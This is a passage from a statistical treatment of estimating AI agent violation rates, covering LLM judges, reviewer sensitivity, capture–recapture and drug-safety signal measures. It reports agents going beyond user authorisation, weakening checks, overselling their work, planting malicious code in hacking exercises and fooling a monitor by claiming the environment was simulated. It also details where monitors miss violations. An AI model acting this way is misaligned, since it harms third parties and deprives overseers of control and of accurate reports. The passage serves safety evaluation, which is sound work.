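Some transcripts cannot show whether a violation occurred, because the run crashed, reached a time limit or lost part of its record. A reviewer's sensitivity does not account for these runs, since even a perfect reviewer could not classify them. Counting them as clean lowers the estimated rate without evidence that they were clean. Leaving them out means assuming that they resemble the other runs, which is unlikely if a safety monitor stopped some of them because the agent was doing something suspicious.

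The safest calculation counts every unresolved run as a violation. Suppose 200 of the developer's 100,000 runs have incomplete transcripts and the rest are clean. If we ignore repeated tasks and missed violations, the upper bound rises from 3 to about 220 in 100,000, so 0.2% of the runs raise it about 75-fold. Other records can lower the bound. For example, if server logs show that only 10 of the 200 agents made any outside connection, the worst case is 10 violations, and the bound falls to 17 in 100,000.

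Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, measured how incomplete logs affect a related estimate. They used records of past runs to predict how much harm an agent would do under a stricter safety gate, which ends a run when a monitor scores an action as too risky. If the log shows that harm occurred but not when, nobody can tell whether the gate would have stopped the run in time. Assuming the worst in those cases raised the upper bound on harm by up to 2.5 times.

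The time of every action is therefore worth recording. So is the state of the environment, because a saved state lets the evaluator restart an interrupted run. Zhao and colleagues also studied gates that block an action and let the agent try again. They restarted only the runs that each gate would have interrupted, and reached the same decisions as a live test while making half as many calls to the agent. If there are too many unresolved runs to restart, the evaluator can restart a random sample.

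A monitor that stops an agent before it acts lowers the rate of violations that occur, but the agent may be just as likely to attempt one when the monitor is absent. The evaluator should also decide whether the rate describes what agents did before the monitor stopped them or what they would have done without it.

### Correcting rates that language models have judged

Checking every flag by hand is impractical when a scan flags millions of transcripts, as Anthropic's did. Researchers have developed several ways to combine many judgements by a language model with a few by people. Most of this work concerns common events, such as wrong answers, and the methods differ in how they behave when events are rare.

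*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends the Rogan–Gladen correction, with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. On pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, so its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. That is tolerable when a large share of pairs are similar, but with a violation rate of 1 in 1,000, false alarms would far outnumber real violations.

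Prediction-powered inference, which dates from 2023, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. People review a random sample of runs, and the evaluator uses the sample to measure how far the judge's rate is from the human one:

p = judge's rate in all runs − (judge's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, this method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction whenever the judge is imperfect. A refinement called PPI++, which gives an unreliable judge less weight, is even more precise. In simulations where the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++. But the simulations used true rates of 10% or more.

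At much lower rates, the human sample will usually contain no violations. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 100,000 runs, and people read 1,000 runs at random and find nothing. The estimate is zero if the judge flagged one of those 1,000, minus 1 in 1,000 if it flagged two, and 1 in 1,000 if it flagged none. None of these results gives information about the violations that the judge misses.

Methods that model the judge's errors have the same difficulty. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit and makes the test stricter when the judge's error rates are uncertain. Its formula estimates the judge's sensitivity from the violations in the human sample, so if the sample contained none, the formula would divide zero by zero.

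*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range learned from the human labels. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when the error rates could vary with the judge's confidence. If the sample contained no violations, however, the default range for sensitivity would be 12.5% to 87.5%, a range set entirely by the prior.

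Another approach is to choose more informative transcripts for people to read. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that random samples give imprecise estimates when defects are rare, and recommends sampling suspicious items more often and reweighting the results. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a similar system for online content, in which a risk score affects an item's chance of being selected but not whether it is judged to violate policy.

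Using a model's score to choose which actions to review works poorly if the score is low for some real violations. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, a random sample would contain about 5.6 frauds on average. The three methods that used a model to choose transactions gave 95% intervals that contained the true rate only 63% to 82% of the time. The intervals from simple random sampling and from prediction-powered inference with random sampling both contained it 92% of the time.

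This probably happened because the model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so the guided methods seldom selected them. A sample without any of these frauds gives an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. An evaluator who mostly read transcripts that a scanner flagged as suspicious would have the same problem, because disguised violations would rarely enter the sample.

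With fewer than ten violations, the most dependable method is still to confirm each flag, use exact Poisson limits for the count, and divide by a cautious estimate of sensitivity. Suppose reviewers confirm 3 violations in 100,000 independent runs, using the process that found 60 of 100 known cases. The best estimate is 3/(100,000 × 0.6), or 5 in 100,000. The upper Poisson limit for three violations, allowing a 2.5% chance of error, is 8.77. Dividing by the cautious sensitivity estimate of 0.497 gives an upper bound of 8.77/(100,000 × 0.497), or about 18 in 100,000.

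A Bayesian model is also usable at these counts if the evaluator publishes the prior. Prediction-powered inference with random sampling came close to its stated accuracy with five or six expected events, but it cannot make up for a human sample that contains no evidence about sensitivity. Without such evidence, the evaluator can ignore the judge and apply the rule of three to the runs that people read in full. If those people found nothing in 1,000 transcripts and missed nothing, the upper bound is 3 in 1,000.

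## Measuring how many violations reviewers miss

The hypothetical developer tested its review process on 100 transcripts known to contain violations and estimated its sensitivity at 60%. Such an estimate is hard to get right because a missed violation looks the same as a clean run until someone reviews the transcript again.

### How misses add up in a staged review

Nobody can read millions of transcripts closely, so large reviews work in stages. A fast filter, such as a search for web addresses, scans every transcript. A language model reads what the filter flags, and people read what the model flags. The process finds a violation only if every stage catches it. If the filter catches 90% of violations, the model 80% and people 95%, and their misses are independent, the process finds 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 68%.

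If the stages tend to miss the same violations, the process finds more than that, up to 80%, the rate of its weakest stage. If they all miss different ones, it finds only 65%. An evaluator can measure the actual rate by sending known violations through the whole process and counting how many the human reviewers confirm at the end.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a two-stage classifier approves or blocks the coding agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of this classifier on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The fast first stage missed 6.6% of them and the full process missed 17%, because the slower second stage let through about 11% of the violations that the first had caught. The second stage also reduced false alarms on ordinary actions from 8.5% to 0.4%.

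Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. Anthropic also generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and a company that reviews a random tenth of its transcripts will find about a tenth of the violations at best.

Anthropic reports that its two-stage automated search of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again. If the search has sensitivity s, its chance of finding all four is s^4, which is 5% when s is 0.47. Taken at face value, the result implies a sensitivity of at least 47% at 95% confidence.

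Even 47% is a generous estimate. Anthropic had already found the four incidents before it ran the wider search, so it could have designed the search with them in mind, and none of them was of a kind that its earlier searches always miss. All four also happened in one partner's exercises, so the filter may have caught them all for the same reason. Finding them again is still a useful check that neither stage was broken.

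### Testing the process on known cases

A better test mixes known violations into ordinary transcripts without telling the reviewers which they are or how many there are. If the process finds all m of them, the lower bound on its sensitivity at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/m), or about 1 − 3/m by the rule of three.

| Known violations, all found | Lower bound on sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
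| 60 | 95% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 300 | 99% |

The test takes little work to run, but good cases are hard to get. Violations from past runs are realistic, but they are few, and someone has already noticed every one. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. With so few cases, the 95% range for the classifier's sensitivity is wide, at roughly 70% to 92%.

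An evaluator can create more cases by instructing an agent to misbehave, but these are often too easy to spot. METR (2025) warns that in MALT, its dataset of agent transcripts, the prompted examples of concerning behaviour are often obvious, while the natural ones are few and lack diversity. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, a third of its miss rate on the real overeager actions. The two sets contain different kinds of violation, so the difference in realism may explain only part of the gap.

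Known cases also lose their value for testing a reviewer once developers have used them to improve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that avoided this problem. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of them with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen its classifier. Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its miss rate across the shared and unseen attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic cautions that the 7% is not the miss rate in real use.

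The reviewers' workload should be realistic too. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one of each tester's approval requests with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A reviewer who reads ten transcripts in a morning, knowing that half contain violations, will probably catch a much larger share of them than they would in ordinary work.

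Drug-safety researchers have similar trouble with software that searches for rare events. Noren and colleagues propose a checklist for people who build or buy such software, and advise them to examine test set design, robustness and how the software fits into people's work. They warn that software looks better than it is when its test set contains an unrealistically large share of real cases. If half the test runs contain violations, almost all of a reviewer's flags may be correct, even though false alarms would far outnumber real violations in ordinary runs, where violations are rare.

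Noren and colleagues also recommend examining individual cases in a structured way alongside the overall statistics. When Anthropic examined overeager actions that its classifier had missed, it found that in most cases the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, so more examples of dangerous commands would probably not fix the problem.

### Auditing transcripts that nobody flagged

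Known cases can only represent violations that someone has thought of. To look for others, the evaluator can have people read, in full, a random sample of the transcripts that the process passed as clean.

*SWE-Duel* (2026) did this on a small scale. In its contest, one coding agent plants a bug and writes a hidden test for it, and another agent tries to repair the bug. To estimate how often the hidden test rejected a good repair, two of the researchers read 50 of the 158 attempts that had failed only that test, drawn with a published random seed. Three were good repairs, an error rate of 6.0% with a 95% range of 2.1% to 16.2%. Two more were ambiguous, and counting them as errors would raise the rate to 10%. All three clear errors came from two tasks, so the true uncertainty is wider than that range.

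An audit of 50 cases was informative because the errors were fairly common, but rare violations are much harder to audit. Anthropic's filter left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. If people read 10,000 of these at random and found no violations, the upper bound on the share with a violation would be 3 in 10,000. There could still be about 141,000 missed violations, compared with the four incidents that Anthropic found. At 15 minutes per transcript, the audit would take 2,500 hours.

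A larger audit would not solve the problem. If four violations remain among the 472 million transcripts, a random sample containing a fraction f of the transcripts would miss all four with probability (1 − f)^4. To lower that probability to 5%, people would have to read 53% of the transcripts, or about 250 million.

Auditors can learn more by concentrating on runs that gave the agent an opportunity to commit a violation. If they read 10,000 of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July search and found nothing new, the search could still have missed about 42 runs with violations. The hypothetical developer has a similar number of runs. With 3 confirmed violations and a clean audit of 10,000 unflagged transcripts, its review could still have missed about 30 violations, so the review's sensitivity could be as low as 9%. The auditors may miss violations too. If they recognise only 80% of the violations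 they read, the review could have missed about 37.

### Comparing two reviewers

Two reviewers who work separately can estimate their own misses without any known cases. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count wild animals. Suppose a language model finds 60 real violations, a person finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The model found 40 of the person's 50, which suggests that its sensitivity is 80%. If so, the 60 violations it found are 80% of the total, and the total is 75. The general formula is:

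total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

The two reviewers found 70 different violations between them, so about five remain undetected. This method requires a second full review, and someone has to confirm each flag because false alarms would inflate the total.

The formula assumes that a violation missed by one reviewer is no harder than average for the other. Anthropic's study of dangerous commands makes it possible to test this assumption, because Anthropic knew the true number. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and 137 of those were among the 143 that the testers refused. The table shows what the formula would have given if nobody had known the total:

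| | Capture–recapture estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | 978 | 1,053 |
| Missed by both reviewers | 35 | 110 |
| Testers' sensitivity | 14.6% | 13.6% |
| Classifier's sensitivity | 95.8% | 89.0% |

The estimated total was only 7% too low, but the estimated number missed by both reviewers was a third of the true number. People and the classifier had trouble with some of the same commands, even though they are very different kinds of reviewer. Two language models would probably overlap more in the commands they have trouble with.

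The error grows when some violations are hard for every reviewer to find. Suppose a corpus contains 80 obvious violations and 20 disguised ones, and each reviewer finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the disguised ones. Each finds 74, and about 65 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 84, which would mean the two reviewers together missed about one violation, but they actually missed 17. Each reviewer's estimated sensitivity is 88%, while the true value is 74%.

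The formula will give too high a total if the reviewers specialise, for example if one looks for network attacks and the other for deceptive messages, because their lists will hardly overlap. More often, reviewers miss the same violations, which makes the total too low, so an evaluator should normally treat the result as an upper limit on sensitivity.

Capture–recapture also needs dozens of violations. Anthropic's July search found three incidents, and the wider search found the same three and one more. The formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 incidents, with none missed. It always estimates that none were missed when one list contains every incident on the other.

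### Checking against an outside record

The remaining method compares the review with evidence from outside the transcripts, such as network logs, cloud bills or complaints. Suppose server logs show that 40 runs connected to addresses outside the exercise. People read all 40 transcripts and confirm 12 violations. The normal review process had flagged 9 of them, so its estimated sensitivity to this kind of violation is 75%, with a 95% range of 43% to 95%.

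Network logs are especially useful because the agent does not normally write them. AISI's security team discovered its incident from network traffic, and Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partner could have reviewed network logs more thoroughly. Comparing logs with transcripts takes little work if the evaluator has kept both and can match them by time and machine. But if an agent deceives someone through a website it is allowed to use, the deception may not show up in a log of connections.

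Complaints are a much weaker check. When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. An evaluator who relied on complaints would have missed both cases. Automated defences can leave better records. PyPI's security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package in less than an hour, months before Anthropic found the run.

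### Error rates in published tests

Several tests of Claude Code's auto-mode classifier are now public, and its miss rate varies about tenfold between them:

| Test cases | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | 7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
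| 24 actions outside the intended scope of a task | 54% |

Anthropic changed the classifier between some of these tests, but the test cases probably matter more. The last row comes from *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested three coding agents on routine jobs such as cancelling tasks and deleting old files. In one job, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, but the benchmark's rules allowed it to delete only the user's own.

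The checker in Claude Code missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, the one in OpenAI's Codex missed 78 of 84, and the one in Qwen Code missed 28 of 35. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of authorised actions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Claude Code and slightly negative for the other two, so their flags are useless for estimating a rate.

The main cause was missing information about what the user had authorised. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool outputs. Yang and colleagues added a statement of the permitted scope and submitted the same actions again:

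| Checker | Missed without the scope | Missed with the scope | Authorised actions blocked without the scope | Authorised actions blocked with the scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

These are best-case results, because the added statements contained the same rules that determined the correct answers. They still suggest that an evaluator should give reviewers a full definition of a violation before switching to a stronger model. Stronger models did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict whenever it reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134.

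A checker can also give different answers about the same actions, so a test of a reviewer should include several passes. Over three passes, Claude Code's default checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the 24 violations, so its measured sensitivity ranged from 33% to 58%.

### Anthropic's tests on its own incidents

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. The auto-mode classifier would have blocked 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run and 55% in the Opus 4.7 incident, but only 7% in the run by an unreleased research model. Anthropic therefore concludes that the classifier would have stopped two of the three incidents. Three incidents are too few to estimate precisely what share of such incidents it would stop, since the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 99%.

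A second monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact, would also have caught two of the three, including the research model's run. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 run, in which it flagged only about 1% of actions because it treated Mythos 5's written claims that the environment was simulated as true. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. In the research model's run, however, the monitor flagged only the written reasoning. An evaluator should therefore measure a monitor's sensitivity both with and without the agent's reasoning.

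Together, the classifier and the second monitor would have caught all three incidents. Even if the pair had been chosen in advance, catching all three would show only that their combined sensitivity was at least 37%.

Other monitors caught every incident, but this is also weak evidence. Anthropic's cyber classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, but they are designed to block hacking and would also flag a legitimate hacking exercise. Anthropic also reports that its new live monitors reliably catch these behaviours, although it built them in response to the incidents.

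A monitor's sensitivity per run can be higher than the share of actions it flags. One flag is enough to send a run to a human reviewer, so a monitor that flags 7% of actions could still find the run. But false alarms also become more likely as runs get longer. At the auto-mode classifier's false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a clean run of 1,000 actions would have a 98% chance of at least one flag if the errors were independent. An evaluator should choose a threshold for the whole run, such as a minimum number of flags, and measure both kinds of error at that threshold.

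### How far people agree

All these tests depend on someone deciding which cases are real violations, and people don't always agree. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in language models' replies, pairs of people agreed on 88.9% of cases, and a model judge agreed with people on 86.7%. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), independent annotators agreed 85.4% of the time on which influences on an agent's actions were invalid.

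Researchers usually also report Cohen's kappa or a similar measure, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Agreement was 0.76 between people in *EUDAIMONIA* and 0.63 in the study of agents' actions. It can be lower for long transcripts. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts looked for invented facts in transcripts of agents working together, and their agreement was only 0.40. A model judge's agreement with the experts' majority vote was higher, at 0.71, probably because a vote cancels out some individual errors. For the same reason, several people should label the known cases that an evaluator uses to measure sensitivity.

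Raw agreement between reviewers is almost meaningless when violations are rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag 5 of 1,000 transcripts. If they flag completely different ones, they still agree on 99.0% of transcripts, but κ is about zero. If they flag four of the same transcripts, raw agreement rises only to 99.8%, while κ rises to 0.80.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found this pattern in a test of coding agents. The κ between a model judge and human annotators was 0.85 for violations that involved reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rarer types. The paper correctly attributes the low values largely to how κ behaves when one answer dominates, and a few cases can change κ a lot. But a value near zero still means that the judge and the annotators hardly ever flagged the same violations. An evaluator should publish how many violations both reviewers flagged and how many only one flagged.

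### A rate measured without a known sensitivity

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), published by the research organisation Transluce, gives one of the few estimates of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Zhang examined 8,600 coding sessions for overselling, in which the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens a check or review without the user's permission.

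Transluce used Claude Opus 5 as the judge and gave it a rubric for each behaviour, with a definition, a step-by-step procedure and worked examples. The judge marked a case as severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code to customers.

| | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
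| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The public sessions come from the collection described in *SWE-chat* (2026), which contains logs that developers chose to publish. These developers were early adopters and may not be typical users. One user accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for the agent to break. Many other sessions had no review process, so the agent could not evade one.

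Transluce tuned the rubrics mainly to avoid false positives among severe cases. Staff ran them on 100 random sessions, read the ones the judge marked as severe, and rewrote the rubrics. They also compared the results with a small set of hand-labelled sessions. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it, and staff reviewed the disagreements. The rubric for monitor evasion also required the judge to treat a case as not severe if the evidence was unclear.

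This makes the severe cases more credible, but it probably made the judge miss more real cases, and Transluce gives no figure for the share it missed. Transluce also found lies of omission harder to catch than active misbehaviour, because the judge had to check the entire transcript for something the agent had not done. If the judge found only half of the severe cases, the true rate of severe monitor evasion in the public sessions would be 3.8% instead of 1.9%.

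An audit would work well here because the collection is small and the behaviour is fairly common. Suppose people read 1,000 of the roughly 4,900 public sessions that the judge had not marked as severe, and found five severe cases of monitor evasion. That would suggest about 24 missed cases in all. If all 95 cases the judge had marked were real, its sensitivity would be about 80%, with a 95% range of roughly 62% to 92%, and the corrected rate would be about 2.4%.

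## Testing whether one model or setting has more violations than others

In AISI's test, Mythos 5 had violations in 9 of its 43 runs, a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The other six models together had violations in 1 of 79 runs. The difference looks too large to be chance, but the runs may also have differed in ways other than the model. Transluce, for example, warned against using its coding sessions to compare models.

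Drug-safety analysts start such a comparison with a table of two rows and two columns:

| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | a = 9 | b = 34 | 43 |
| Other six models | c = 1 | d = 78 | 79 |
| Total | 10 | 112 | 122 |

In a drug database, every record is a report of harm, so the columns have a different meaning. Here a is the number of reports that link the drug to the reaction of interest, and b is the number that link it to any other reaction. The second row gives the same counts for all other drugs. Without a denominator, analysts can compare only shares of reports.

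### Four measures of disproportionality

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, proposed dividing one share by the other:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Their rule flags a signal if there are at least three reports, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is at least 2 and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table is from what we would expect if the rows did not differ. A value of 4 corresponds roughly to the 5% significance level.

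The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c)

The usual threshold is a 95% interval entirely above 1. When the event is a small part of both rows, the ROR and PRR are almost equal.

Bate, Lindquist and colleagues (1998) introduced the information component (IC) for the WHO's database in *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation*. It compares the observed count with the count we would expect if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. In its current form, with N as the total number of records, the calculation is:

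E = (a + b) × (a + c) / N

IC = log₂[(a + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)]

An IC of 0 means the event occurred as often as expected, and each additional point doubles the ratio of observed to expected events. Analysts flag a signal when the lower limit of the 95% interval is above 0. *Cardiovascular Toxicities of Ibrutinib*, a study of a blood-cancer drug, also required an expected count above 3.

DuMouchel (1999) developed the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) in *Bayesian Data Mining in Large Frequency Tables*, using reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The method assumes that each combination of drug and reaction has a true ratio, λ, and that its count follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ × E. It estimates a prior for λ from all the combinations in the database, then updates that prior with the count for one combination:

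EBGM = exp(average of ln λ after the update)

The prior is a mixture of two gamma distributions, which lets most combinations have ratios near 1 while a few have much higher ones. The usual threshold is a posterior 5th percentile of λ of at least 2.

### Why one event is not a hundredfold excess

Suppose a model has used a tool so rarely that the evaluator expects 0.01 violations, and one occurs. The observed count is 100 times the expected count. But the chance of seeing a violation when 0.01 are expected is about 1%, so an evaluator who screens 10,000 such combinations of model and tool will find about 100 excesses this large by chance.

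The IC and the EBGM deal with this through shrinkage, which pulls a ratio towards 1 when there is little evidence behind it. The IC does this by adding a half to both the observed and expected counts. A raw ratio of 100 shrinks to 1.5/0.51, or 2.9, if it comes from one violation where 0.01 was expected, but only to 100.5/1.5, or 67, if it comes from 100 violations where one was expected.

Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2013), in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios*, showed that the same adjustment works for any ratio of observed to expected counts. The lower limit of the IC is approximately:

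IC − 3.3/√(a + 0.5) − 2/(a + 0.5)^1.5

If one violation is observed where 0.01 was expected, the IC is 1.56 and its lower limit is −2.2, well below the signal threshold of 0. One or two violations can never raise the lower limit above 0, however small the expected count.

Shrinkage mainly removes false alarms, but it can also mean that a real signal needs more reports to cross the threshold. The ibrutinib study and *Cardiovascular Toxicity of Carfilzomib*, which examined another cancer drug, both instead describe shrinkage as a way to reduce false negatives.

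### The measures applied to AISI's runs

For now, suppose that AISI's 122 runs were independent. The measures then give these results for Mythos 5:

| Measure | Result | Signal? |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | 16.5, with a chi-squared of 11.8 | Yes |
| ROR | About 21 (95% interval 2.5 to 170) | Yes |
| IC | 1.24, with a lower limit of about 0.10 | Yes, barely |
| EBGM | Cannot be estimated from two rows | – |

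The interval for the ROR is wide because models other than Mythos 5 had only one violation. The variance of the ROR's logarithm is 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d, which is 1.15 here. That one violation is c, so 1/c accounts for 1.00 of the variance. More runs with Mythos 5 would hardly narrow the interval.

An IC of 1.24 means that Mythos 5 had about 2.4 times the expected number of violations, whereas its PRR is 16.5. The two differ so much because the expected count, 43 × 10/122 = 3.5, is calculated from a total of 10 violations that includes Mythos 5's own nine. Mythos 5 provided 35% of the runs, so its observed count could not have exceeded 2.8 times the expected count even if it had caused every violation. This limit hardly matters in a database with thousands of drugs, but it makes the IC a poor measure of the size of a difference between a few models.

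An evaluator can instead calculate the expected count from the other models alone. That gives 43 × 1/79 = 0.54 violations and a shrunken ratio of 9.5/1.04, or about 9. But the formula for the lower limit no longer applies, because it treats the expected count as known, and this one is estimated from a single violation.

Readers should also check which formula a study calls "ROR". The ibrutinib study uses the name for (a + 0.5)/(E + 0.5), the ratio inside the logarithm of the IC. For Mythos 5, that formula gives 2.4 instead of 21.

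### With known run counts, compare the rates

AISI has the denominators that drug databases lack, so it can directly compare the rate for Mythos 5 (20.9%) with the rate for the others (1.3%). The PRR is then the ratio of these two rates, and the other measures add little.

The difference between the rates is often more useful than their ratio. Here the difference is 19.7 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 9 to 34 by Newcombe's method, which suits small counts. The difference is also more stable: if the other models had had two violations instead of one, the ratio would have halved to 8.3, while the difference would have fallen only to 18.4 points. If they had had none, the ratio would have been infinite.

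An evaluator can use Fisher's exact test to check whether chance could explain the result. The test gives the probability that Mythos 5 would have at least nine of the ten runs with a violation if those ten were spread at random among the 122 runs. That probability is 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,000.

A direct comparison can reveal more when each model has more runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often five models cheated in AISI's hacking evaluations. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If every model had 475 runs, the difference of 6.3 percentage points has a 95% range of about 2.4 to 10.3, before adjusting for repeated tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs, and chance could easily explain the gap between it and GPT-5.4.

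The IC would not flag GPT-5.4, which has 67 cases against an expected 52, because the lower limit is just below 0. But in a direct comparison, GPT-5.4's rate is 14.1% and the other four models' combined rate is 10.2%, a gap that chance would produce only about 1.5% of the time.

### What survives when the runs are linked

Neither approach is valid if runs influenced one another, as AISI's runs did when later agents reused an earlier agent's accounts. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used an "inherited account" in its run. The only violation in the comparison group may therefore have resulted from another agent's earlier violations.

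One way to allow for this is to multiply the variance of the log odds ratio by a design effect. The 95% interval includes 1 once the design effect exceeds about 2.1. With a design effect of 3, the same as for the related break-ins in Anthropic's July search, the interval runs from about 0.5 to 790.

Another way is to count only the violations that started a chain. AISI wrote that the cases came primarily from "a single sustained line of activity by one agent", so there may have been few separate starts. If every model were equally prone to violations, a Mythos 5 run would start any given chain with a probability of 43/122, or 35%. The table shows how quickly the evidence weakens:

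| How the violations are counted | Chance of a result this extreme if all models were equally prone |
|---|---|
| Ten independent runs, nine of them with Mythos 5 | 0.03% |
| Four chains, all started by Mythos 5 | 1.4% |
| Three chains, all started by Mythos 5 | 4.2% |
| Two chains, both started by Mythos 5 | 12% |
| One chain, started by Mythos 5 | 35% |

The July data alone therefore cannot establish how much worse Mythos 5 was than the other models, or even that it was worse, unless at least three of its runs went wrong independently.

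AISI later ran a comparison designed for the purpose. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge had a permitted target and started with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The simulations had no internet access, so the agents could not leave accounts or messages online for one another. The researchers recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

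| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

This is much better evidence that Mythos 5 behaves worse than GPT-5.6 Sol under the same conditions. Even if repeated runs of a challenge added no information, leaving 100 effective runs per model, the 53-point difference would have a 95% range of about 42 to 64 points.

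The reasons for the differences are less clear. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models behave better or are better at recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89% of its runs that the tool results were fabricated.

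Low rates can also reflect a lack of skill. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did not complete an attack, the main reason they wrote down was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's rate of 0% might therefore rise if attacks became easier. Opus 4.8 also often ran out of context, so its rate might have been higher in longer runs.

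### Differences that the model did not cause

A difference in tasks can make equally safe models look very different, a problem called confounding. In this invented example, both models commit violations in 1 in 1,000 coding runs and 1 in 100 hacking exercises:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding runs | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Hacking exercises | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Violations in coding runs | 9 | 1 |
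| Violations in hacking exercises | 10 | 90 |
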